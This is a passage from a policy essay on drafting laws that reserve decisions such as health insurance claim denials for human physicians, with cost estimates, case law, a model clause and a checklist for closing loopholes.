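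> For each refusal, the insurer must record at the time what the software recommended, which original records the physician opened, any contact with the patient's doctor, and the physician's reasons. The insurer must keep this record for six years. If the record is missing, a court must presume that no reviewing physician made the decision unless the insurer proves otherwise. A complete record does not by itself prove that a reviewing physician made the decision.

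Without the last sentence, developers could use the list to build software that generates convincing logs. The presumption should apply only to the insurer's civil liability, because a physician who faces prison is entitled to have the prosecution prove the offence.

Companies will also argue that their records are trade secrets. The Amsterdam appeal court rejected that as a reason to withhold information relevant to explaining algorithmic decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber still didn't give two of the drivers what the court had ordered. A lower court then made it pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the drivers' union ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. A daily penalty suits withheld records because the company pays more the longer it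 withholds them.

### What happens to the decision

A law can treat a decision made in breach of the rule in three ways. It can make the decision void, meaning it never had any legal effect, or voidable, meaning it stands until somebody entitled to challenge it does so. It can also leave the decision valid and punish whoever broke the rule.

Ohio's HB 469 would void the appointment of an AI director. Voiding works well when only the wrongdoer relied on the act. For example, K&L Gates' *California Employment Law Update for 2026* describes a law that voids contracts that require workers to pay a "quit fee" or repay certain debts when they leave a job, and workers lose nothing when those contracts are voided.

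Making an act void because a required review is missing works badly when other people have relied on the act. If an insurer's approval were void for this reason, the insurer could try to recover the cost of an operation from the hospital, and the hospital might bill the patient.

Courts faced this problem long ago with public officials and developed the de facto officer doctrine. Under this doctrine, the official acts of someone who appears to hold an office remain valid even if a defect in their appointment is discovered later. Without it, a mistake in electing a county clerk could cast doubt on every deed the clerk had recorded.

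*Norton v. Shelby County* (1886) shows what can happen when the doctrine doesn't apply. A Tennessee county board had issued bonds to pay for railroad stock. The state's courts held that the law creating the board was unconstitutional, and the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that there had never been an office for the board's members to hold, even in appearance. The bonds were therefore void, and an investor who had bought some could not collect.

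A timely objection can overcome the doctrine. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), a member of the Coast Guard challenged the appointment of two judges while they were still hearing his appeal. The Supreme Court refused to uphold their ruling under the doctrine and gave him a new hearing.

The two cases suggest a sensible approach for human-only roles, in which outsiders can rely on the act and the person it harmed can undo it. But a drafter shouldn't depend on the doctrine to achieve this, because it deals with someone who acted without a proper appointment, while the physician in the insurance example has a proper appointment but didn't act.

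Undoing a refusal also has to achieve something. If the claim merely becomes undecided again, the insurer can have a physician read the file and refuse it properly the next day. In 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers whom it had dismissed by automated means, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber had not defended that case, which limits its weight, but the remedy gave the drivers their work back rather than a second review. The insurance rule can do the same:

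> If no reviewing physician decided a refusal, the refusal stands until the patient or the regulator challenges it. If the challenge succeeds, the insurer must cover the treatment as if it had approved the claim, unless the claim was fraudulent. A breach of this section never invalidates an approval.

The insurer will end up covering some treatment that a careful physician would have refused. This is a real drawback, though the patient's own doctor did order the treatment. The regulator needs the right to challenge refusals because many patients never appeal. With that right, a regulator that finds a batch of unread refusals can reopen all of them.

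Employment is a harder case because by the time a court rules, the employer may have hired a replacement who did nothing wrong. SB 947 forbids employers to use output they can't corroborate, but doesn't specify whether a dismissal based on such output is valid. CDF Labor Law lists reinstatement among the remedies the Labor Commissioner can order. Leaving reinstatement to the Commissioner's discretion is probably better than automatically voiding every such dismissal.

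### Who should be liable

The rule should make both the signer and the organisation liable, but for different things. If only the signer is liable, the organisation can replace one frightened physician with another. Penalising only the organisation gives the physician little reason to resist, and the organisation may treat the penalties as a cost of business.

The best-known model of personal certification is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report and that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood. They must also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and certify that they have evaluated them and told the auditors about serious weaknesses. Section 906 requires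 a second certification. An executive who gives it knowing that the report doesn't comply faces up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully.

The robo-signers in the mortgage cases swore only to the contents of a document. Executives under section 302 also answer for the system that produced it, so they can't simply reply that they trusted their staff. That responsibility for the system is worth copying in human-only role requirements.

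Evidence on whether the certifications work is mixed. In 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, ordered nearly a thousand large companies to certify their accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found that investors hardly reacted. Hirtle studied only bank holding companies and found that their shares rose on certification, especially at banks that were hard for outsiders to assess. Cohen, Dey and Lys found that after the Act, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but did more to make their earnings look better in other ways, such as cutting discretionary spending. None of these studies isolates the effect of a signature, because the Act changed much else at the same time.

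In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, even though all five of the hospital company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty over its $2.7 billion accounting fraud. It is hard for prosecutors to prove what a senior executive knew, but civil enforcement requires less proof. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that the SEC can sue executives over false certifications, and can recover their bonuses after misconduct at the company even if they took no part in it.

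#### Moral crumple zones

M.C. Elish, one of the researchers behind the term "liability sponge", has also argued that the human nearest to an automated system tends to absorb the blame when it fails. Elish calls this human a "moral crumple zone" because the blame they take protects the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude stalled the plane. Public accounts focused much more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them out of practice.

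A few selected accidents can't show how often this happens, and the human is sometimes at fault. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber's supervision. Uber had recently cut the crew in each car from two people to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

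A drafter can respond by attaching liability to the people who make such choices:

> Anyone who sets a reviewing physician's workload, time limits, pay or software is liable for a breach that those arrangements made likely. A physician is liable only for signing a refusal that they know they did not decide. Each quarter, the executive in charge of claims must certify that every reviewing physician had the time and records to comply.

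The physician who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds is still liable, because nobody could do that unknowingly, but one who reads the file and misses a mistake is not. The executive will probably ask managers to sign certificates of their own, as executives do under Sarbanes-Oxley. These certificates are useful for finding out what happened, but they shouldn't be a defence.

### Whether breaking the rule pays

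On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaint in 2020, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software deactivated drivers suspected of fraud or with low ratings, with a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber is appealing. It called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

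Uber's €825 million fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after Meta's €1.2 billion penalty, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The authority that imposed it has not published the number of drivers affected, but even if there were 10,000, the fine would be about €82,500 per driver. By comparison, SB 947's civil penalty is $500 per violation.

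Large fines deter little if they are rare. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03 percent of its cases from 2018 to 2023, and that nearly 40 percent of the value of all GDPR fines has been annulled or is under challenge.

An insurer saves money by skipping a review if the review would cost more than the penalty for one violation multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. In the example of 400 refusals a day, a proper review cost $30. If the penalty is SB 947's $500, skipping that review saves money when the chance of having to pay is below 6 percent.

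Over 250 working days, the insurer makes 100,000 refusals and saves about $3 million. The chance of an investigation that would remove the profit depends heavily on how many violations the regulator can prove:

| Violations the regulator can prove | Penalty for the year | Chance of investigation needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | $50 million | 6 percent |
| One in ten | $5 million | 60 percent |
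| Only the 200 that patients complained about | $100,000 | Even certainty would leave a $2.9 million profit |

This is the strongest reason for the presumption about missing records, which could move the insurer from the bottom row to the top. Keeping records for longer also helps. If an investigation can go back three years, each refusal could be caught in any of three years, so a yearly chance of investigation of about 2 percent is enough.

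A higher penalty can also make up for a low chance of detection. If the chance is 1 percent, the penalty has to exceed $3,000 per refusal, and if it is 0.03 percent, the penalty has to exceed $100,000. However, the Dutch figure of 0.03 percent measures fines per case handled rather than the chance that a company breaking the law has to pay.

An insurer that skips reviews may save more than their cost if it can also refuse claims that it would otherwise have paid. Cigna's officials, for example, expected to save about $135 on each additional refusal of a test for nerve damage. To offset that saving, the chance of incurring a $500 penalty must be higher, at 27 percent.

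#### Private claims

An earlier version of SB 947 let workers sue, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*. The final text, in GovBuddy, leaves enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. Whoever brings a civil action may seek "injunctive relief, including punitive damages", which is muddled because an injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, not an award of money. Employees may try to use California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets them sue for many Labor Code penalties on the state's behalf, but SB 947 doesn't mention it.

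The law on quit fees that K&L Gates describes is much stronger because it lets workers recover their actual damages or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. If the insurance rule had the same minimum, skipping reviews would no longer save the insurer money once 600 of the 100,000 patients sued successfully, even without a regulator. A class action could cover all of them at once. However, federal law may block such claims by patients in employer-sponsored health plans, so the regulator's penalties would still matter.

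#### Whistleblowers

The insurer's employees are the people most likely to know about unread refusals. SB 947 protects employees who complain from retaliation but doesn't pay them. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when the sanctions exceed $1 million. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied large American corporate frauds and found that employees exposed 41 percent of those in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim a share of what the government recovers, though other differences between the industries may also contribute to the gap.

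Suppose ten people at the insurer know that nobody reads the files, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is nearly 10 percent, which is above the 6 percent needed if the regulator can then prove every violation. A 20 percent reward on a $50 million penalty would be $10 million, so each person's chance of reporting may be higher than 1 percent. The physician who signed the refusals is the best witness, but will keep quiet if reporting the practice means losing a licence. The rule should therefore waive the physician's penalty if they report it before an investigation begins.

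## A worked example: a rule that only a doctor may deny a health insurance claim

Arizona and California already reserve some health insurance denials for doctors or other licensed professionals, and Florida's House passed a rule on human review in 2026. A drafter can start from their wording, which also shows what an insurer's lawyers would look for.

### Three existing texts

Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025) took effect on 1 July 2026. Before an insurer denies a claim on the basis of medical necessity, the medical director must "individually review the denial" and "exercise independent medical judgment". The director may not "rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The same duties apply before an insurer refuses prior authorisation (advance approval of a treatment).

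"Any other source" works well because it covers a nurse, a contractor and an AI agent without having to define AI. The text never mentions AI, although the Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) presents it as a law against AI as "the final decision-maker". Requiring the doctor to review "the denial" is a weaker choice, since that could mean just the agent's draft.

A stricter House version, also published by the Arizona Legislature, would have banned using AI to deny claims on medical grounds, required a health care provider to review "each claim", and made it unprofessional conduct to deny a claim without reviewing it. The enacted law has none of these provisions. Another Arizona law, in force since September 2025, removed the requirement that the medical director sign written denials of prior authorisation. Insurers must still keep internal records of which director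 was responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. HB 2175 sets no penalty of its own, and there seems to be no public record of anyone enforcing it in its first five months.

Under the California Legislature's more detailed *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide what is medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law binds contractors as well as insurers. A denial letter to the patient's doctor must name the professional responsible and give a direct telephone number, and the regulator may impose a penalty for each failure.

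California has enforced the human requirement at least once. The Department of Managed Health Care's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) reports a $500,000 fine on Cigna for improperly denying claims as not medically necessary. Becker's *12 payers recently fined by states* adds that no physician had exercised clinical judgment. Cigna also agreed to review the denied claims again. Neither account mentions the paragraph on AI that SB 1120 added, so the fine may rest entirely on older parts of the law.

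Florida's HB 527 passed the House 108 to 0 on 5 March 2026 and died in a Senate committee eight days later, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026). It had the most demanding verb of the three. If AI had assisted with a claim, a "qualified human professional" would have had to analyse the facts and the policy "independently of any artificial intelligence system" before denying the claim or reducing the payment. But the bill didn't require a doctor, because the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) defined that professional as any individual with authority to adjust or deny claims. The insurer would have had to record the date and time of each decision. A committee changed the bill so that the insurer's letter would give an identifier instead of the professional's name, according to the staff analysis, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026).

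Neither legislature had a cost estimate for its rule. Arizona's fiscal note (Moss, *HB 2175*) states that the impact could not be estimated in advance, and Florida's staff called the cost to insurers "indeterminate". A rough figure in doctor-hours is easy to work out once the wording is specific enough.

### The first draft and the insurer

The simplest version of the rule is one sentence:

> A denial shall be made by a licensed physician.

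Suppose an insurer's AI agent proposes 10,000 denials a month on medical grounds. The insurer's own doctors handle 7,000 of them and a contractor's doctors handle 3,000. At the 12 minutes a file and $150 an hour assumed earlier, reviewing every file takes 2,000 doctor-hours a month and costs $300,000. An insurer that skipped the reviews would save as much as Cigna's Californian fine in less than two months.

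The insurer can try to evade the rule in at least six ways.

#### A company as the physician

The insurer sets up a medical corporation, has the state register it and calls it the "licensed physician". The software's denials are then the corporation's denials, and no doctor spends any time on them. A court would probably reject this, but the draft leaves the court to work that out. The new wording settles it:

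> A "reviewing physician" is a natural person with a current licence to practise medicine in this state. Only a reviewing physician may decide to deny a claim.

This costs an honest insurer very little, though it may have to get local licences for doctors who work from other states. It would also barely constrain a dishonest insurer, because at the 1.2 seconds per claim reported at Cigna, one doctor could sign all 10,000 denials in 3.3 hours.

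#### Doctors at a contractor

The insurer now sends every file to the contractor, whose doctors sign whatever arrives, and each company holds the other responsible. The rule so far says who may decide a denial, but not who must make sure of it. The repair borrows the look-through wording that makes both companies responsible:

> The insurer must ensure that a reviewing physician decides every denial, whoever does the work. Anyone who works on denials for the insurer must also comply.

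The definition of a reviewing physician now also includes the words "and experience treating the condition at issue", so that the contractor can't use just any doctor. California requires the professional to be "competent", which is harder to check than a work history.

An honest insurer will want to check its contractor's work. Having its own doctors re-examine a tenth of the contractor's 3,000 denials would add 60 hours of work a month. Rare conditions will need outside specialists, who may charge more than $150 an hour. The change lets a regulator identify who is liable, but a doctor can still sign all 3,000 denials in 3.3 hours.

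#### A subsidiary's model that settles the result

A patient's doctor asks for 30 days in a nursing home. The insurer's subsidiary runs a model, similar to naviHealth's, that projects 14 days, and the insurer approves 14. Coverage ends on day 15. The insurer maintains that it never denied anything and that no doctor therefore had to review the case.

Arizona's law is open to this argument because it applies only to a "denial". California's covers decisions to "modify" a request as well, which is the better approach:

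> A "denial" includes an approval of less than the treating doctor requested. Software's output is not a reason to deny.

The second sentence covers cases that reach a physician. The projection may prompt the physician to look more closely, but the reason for stopping at 14 days has to come from the patient's condition. Arizona's "solely" is weaker because a director could rely on the projection and one other thing.

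If an honest insurer approves less than the patient's doctor requested in another 1,000 cases a month, its physicians need 200 more hours to review them. The insurer also loses some of the value of a good model, because it can no longer rely on the model's projection alone. An insurer that has its physicians sign all 11,000 cases unread still needs less than four hours of their time a month.

#### Denials in batches

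One doctor selects 50 files and clicks once. The doctor is human, licensed and experienced, and the insurer maintains that the doctor decided all 50.

The wording so far might be enough to defeat this in court. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reports that, in the patients' lawsuit against Cigna, Judge Drozd rejected the company's reading of its own plan, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". But he was interpreting a plan, and the case was still at an early stage 20 months after the patients sued. He also found that three of them lacked standing to challenge the software, because a Cigna medical officer had sworn that it hadn't denied their claims. They had no evidence to the contrary, and it's hard to see how a patient could get any without records.

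A drafter can save the next patient some of this trouble:

> The physician must review the original records that bear on each denial, decide it separately and write the reasons. No physician may decide more than 30 denials a day across all insurers. If no reviewing physician decided a denial, the insurer must cover the treatment. If there is no record made at the time, a court must presume that no reviewing physician decided the denial, unless the insurer proves otherwise.

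Writing the reasons for a denial takes perhaps two minutes, or 367 hours a month for 11,000 denials. The cap restricts an honest insurer less than it might seem to, because a doctor who spends six hours a day on files, at 14 minutes each, decides about 25. But an insurer that gives all its simple files to one fast doctor, who might properly decide a hundred in a day, will have to divide them among more doctors.

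#### A doctor with an agent

The doctor now opens each file separately, as the rule requires, and has a second AI agent review the records and write the reasons. The doctor reads only the agent's last line, which says the denial is sound, and clicks to approve it. At ten seconds a file, this takes 31 hours a month. The insurer's log shows 11,000 separate reviews, with reasons that a regulator may find good.

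"Review" allowed this, because a doctor can plausibly claim to have reviewed records with the help of software. Changing the verb and adding "personally" makes the claim much harder:

> The physician must personally read the original records that bear on each denial, decide each one separately and write the reasons. Software may find records, but its output does not count as a review or as a reason to deny. The denial letter must give the physician's name and direct telephone number.

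The telephone number requirement comes from California. A treating doctor who calls to ask about the patient's last scan will find out fairly quickly whether the physician who denied the claim has seen it. Unfortunately, Florida's bill replaced the physician's name with an identifier, although insurers' staff have some reason to worry about harassment. California's rule addresses part of that worry by limiting the name to letters to doctors and other providers. The final clause keeps that limit.

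If one treating doctor in twenty calls and each call takes ten minutes, an honest insurer needs 92 more hours a month. If AI agents later become good enough that a doctor could safely spend four minutes on a file instead of 12, the duty to read would take nearly 1,500 doctor-hours a month that the insurer could otherwise save, and a legislature should look at the rule again.

A physician who reads only the few pages the agent picked out and writes two lines might take three minutes. That adds up to 550 hours a month, or 642 with the calls. This is the first version of the rule that requires more than a few days of a doctor's time even if the insurer does the minimum.

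#### Denials under another name

The insurer's cheapest remaining option is to have its agent return claims as "incomplete requests" instead of denying them. The agent first asks for a recent assessment of how well the patient can walk. When the assessment arrives, the agent asks for a specialist's opinion of it. No physician is involved because no claim has been denied, and some patients will give up.

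An early draft of Arizona's law would have allowed much of this. It required individual review unless a denial was due to "a lack of administrative completeness", according to a summary from the Arizona House of Representatives. The enacted text dropped that exception but applies only to denials based on medical necessity, so whether a denial needs review still depends on how the insurer labels it.

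California lets insurers request only "reasonably necessary" information and requires them to specify what is missing. But the normal five business days for a decision begin only when the insurer has received all the information it reasonably needed and requested. An insurer that keeps requesting more information can keep this period from starting, unless the regulator objects that the requests were unreasonable.

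Regulators have met similar problems with other labels. In January 2026, California fined Anthem Blue Cross $15 million over its handling of complaints. Among other failures, Anthem repeatedly failed to classify patients' complaints as grievances, which would have entitled the patients to a timely answer (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The problems had lasted more than a decade despite earlier penalties. Anthem must now work with an independent auditor for up to four years (DMHC, 2026). Maryland's regulator fined Cigna $80,000 and told it to stop automatically changing some doctors' billing codes to cheaper ones, which reduced the payment on a claim without denying it (Becker's, *Maryland fines Cigna $80K, demands halt to automatic downcoding*).

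Repairing the rule by requiring a physician for every unpaid claim would take far too much of doctors' time. Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024* reports figures from the health research group KFF for plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. Insurers cited medical necessity or benefit limits in only 5 percent of in-network denials and administrative reasons in 25 percent. If this insurer's 10,000 medical denials were 5 percent of its total, it would issue 200,000 denials a month, and reviewing them all would take 40,000 hours. Many of these claims are presumably duplicates or have the wrong member number, and don't need a doctor's review.

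The House version of Arizona's bill had a better dividing line, "any other reason that involves the use of medical judgment". A clerk can see that a form lacks a date of birth. Whether the file needs another assessment of the patient's walking is a medical question:

> A "denial" is any refusal of coverage, or approval of less than the treating doctor requested, on a ground that needs medical judgment, whatever anyone calls it. The insurer may ask once for missing records and must name them. A reviewing physician must decide within five business days of the reply, or within 30 days of the request if no reply comes. If no reviewing physician decides by that deadline, the claim is approved.

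The last sentence has a precedent in Arizona, which treats a prior authorisation request as granted if the insurer misses its deadline, according to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2175*. A bill should also copy California's 72-hour limit for urgent cases.

Honest insurers receive incomplete files, and sometimes the missing records never come. If a physician has to decide 1,000 of these files a month, the insurer needs about 242 more hours a month, including time for the reasons and the calls. The insurer will also sometimes pay for a treatment because it missed a deadline.

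### What each version costs

| Version of the rule | Doctor-hours a month, honest insurer | Doctor-hours a month, doing the least the wording might allow |
|---|---|---|
| Bare draft | 2,000 | 0, if a company can be the physician |
| Natural person | 2,000 | 3 |
| Contractors covered | 2,060 | 3 |
| Partial approvals covered | 2,260 | 4 |
| Separate decisions, with reasons and a cap | 2,627 | 31 |
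| Personal reading | 2,718 | 642, or almost none if it relabels denials |
| Relabelling covered | 2,960 | 700 |

Under the final version, the honest insurer spends $444,000 a month, 48 percent more than before, or $37 for each of the 12,000 decisions the rule now covers. The other insurer's costs rise from nothing to $105,000. Closing the large gap that remains depends on audits and tests of the physicians' work, because adding another adjective to the rule is unlikely to do it.

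### The final clause

> *Model clause (the author's own draft, not enacted anywhere)*
>
> 1. A "reviewing physician" is a natural person with a current licence to practise medicine in this state and experience treating the condition at issue.
> 2. A "denial" is any refusal of coverage, or approval of less than the treating doctor requested, on a ground that needs medical judgment, whatever anyone calls it.
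> 3. The insurer must ensure that a reviewing physician decides every denial, whoever does the work. Anyone who works on denials for the insurer must also comply.
> 4. The physician must personally read the original records that bear on each denial, decide it separately and write the reasons. Software may find records, but its output is neither a review nor a reason to deny.
> 5. No physician may decide more than 30 denials a day across all insurers. Letters to the treating doctor must give the physician's name and direct telephone number.
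> 6. The insurer may ask once for missing records, which it must name. A reviewing physician must decide within five business days of the reply, or within 30 days of the request if no reply comes. If no reviewing physician decides in time, the claim is approved.
> 7. If no reviewing physician decided a denial, the insurer must cover the treatment. If there is no record made at the time, a court must presume that no reviewing physician decided the denial, unless the insurer proves otherwise.

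A full bill would surround this with penalties, a regulator's right to inspect and test, and protection for physicians who disagree with the software.

### What the clause cannot stop

- A physician may read every file and always agree with the agent, whether out of laziness or because the agent is right. Only tests such as planted errors can tell the two apart.
- The agent still chooses which pages to put in front of the physician.
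- The insurer can still adjust which claims go to a physician at all, as eviCore reportedly did.
- Coverage criteria can be so narrow that a careful physician who applies them has to deny the claim. The clause requires the physician's own view, but an employee will probably hesitate to set the company's criteria aside.
- The insurer can drop a treatment from the policy. Refusing to pay for an excluded treatment usually needs no medical judgment, so the clause doesn't apply.
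- A physician at home can photograph the records and ask an AI agent on a personal phone what to write. The insurer may not even know.
- The clause does nothing for patients who accept a wrong denial. In KFF's figures, patients appealed fewer than 1 percent of denials.

### A checklist for any human-only rule

A drafter can put the same questions to a rule about teachers, directors or lawyers:

1. Could a company or a program hold the role under these words?
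2. If a contractor or subsidiary does the work, who has broken the rule?
3. Could software settle the result before the human sees the case?
4. What is the least the human could do and still claim to comply? Multiply that by a month's cases and see how many hours it comes to.
5. Could the human have an AI agent do that part too?
6. What else could the organisation call the decision?
7. Which record would show a breach, and could the organisation produce that record without a human?
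8. What does the person affected get if nobody decided?
9. What does honest compliance cost, and would breaking the rule be cheaper?
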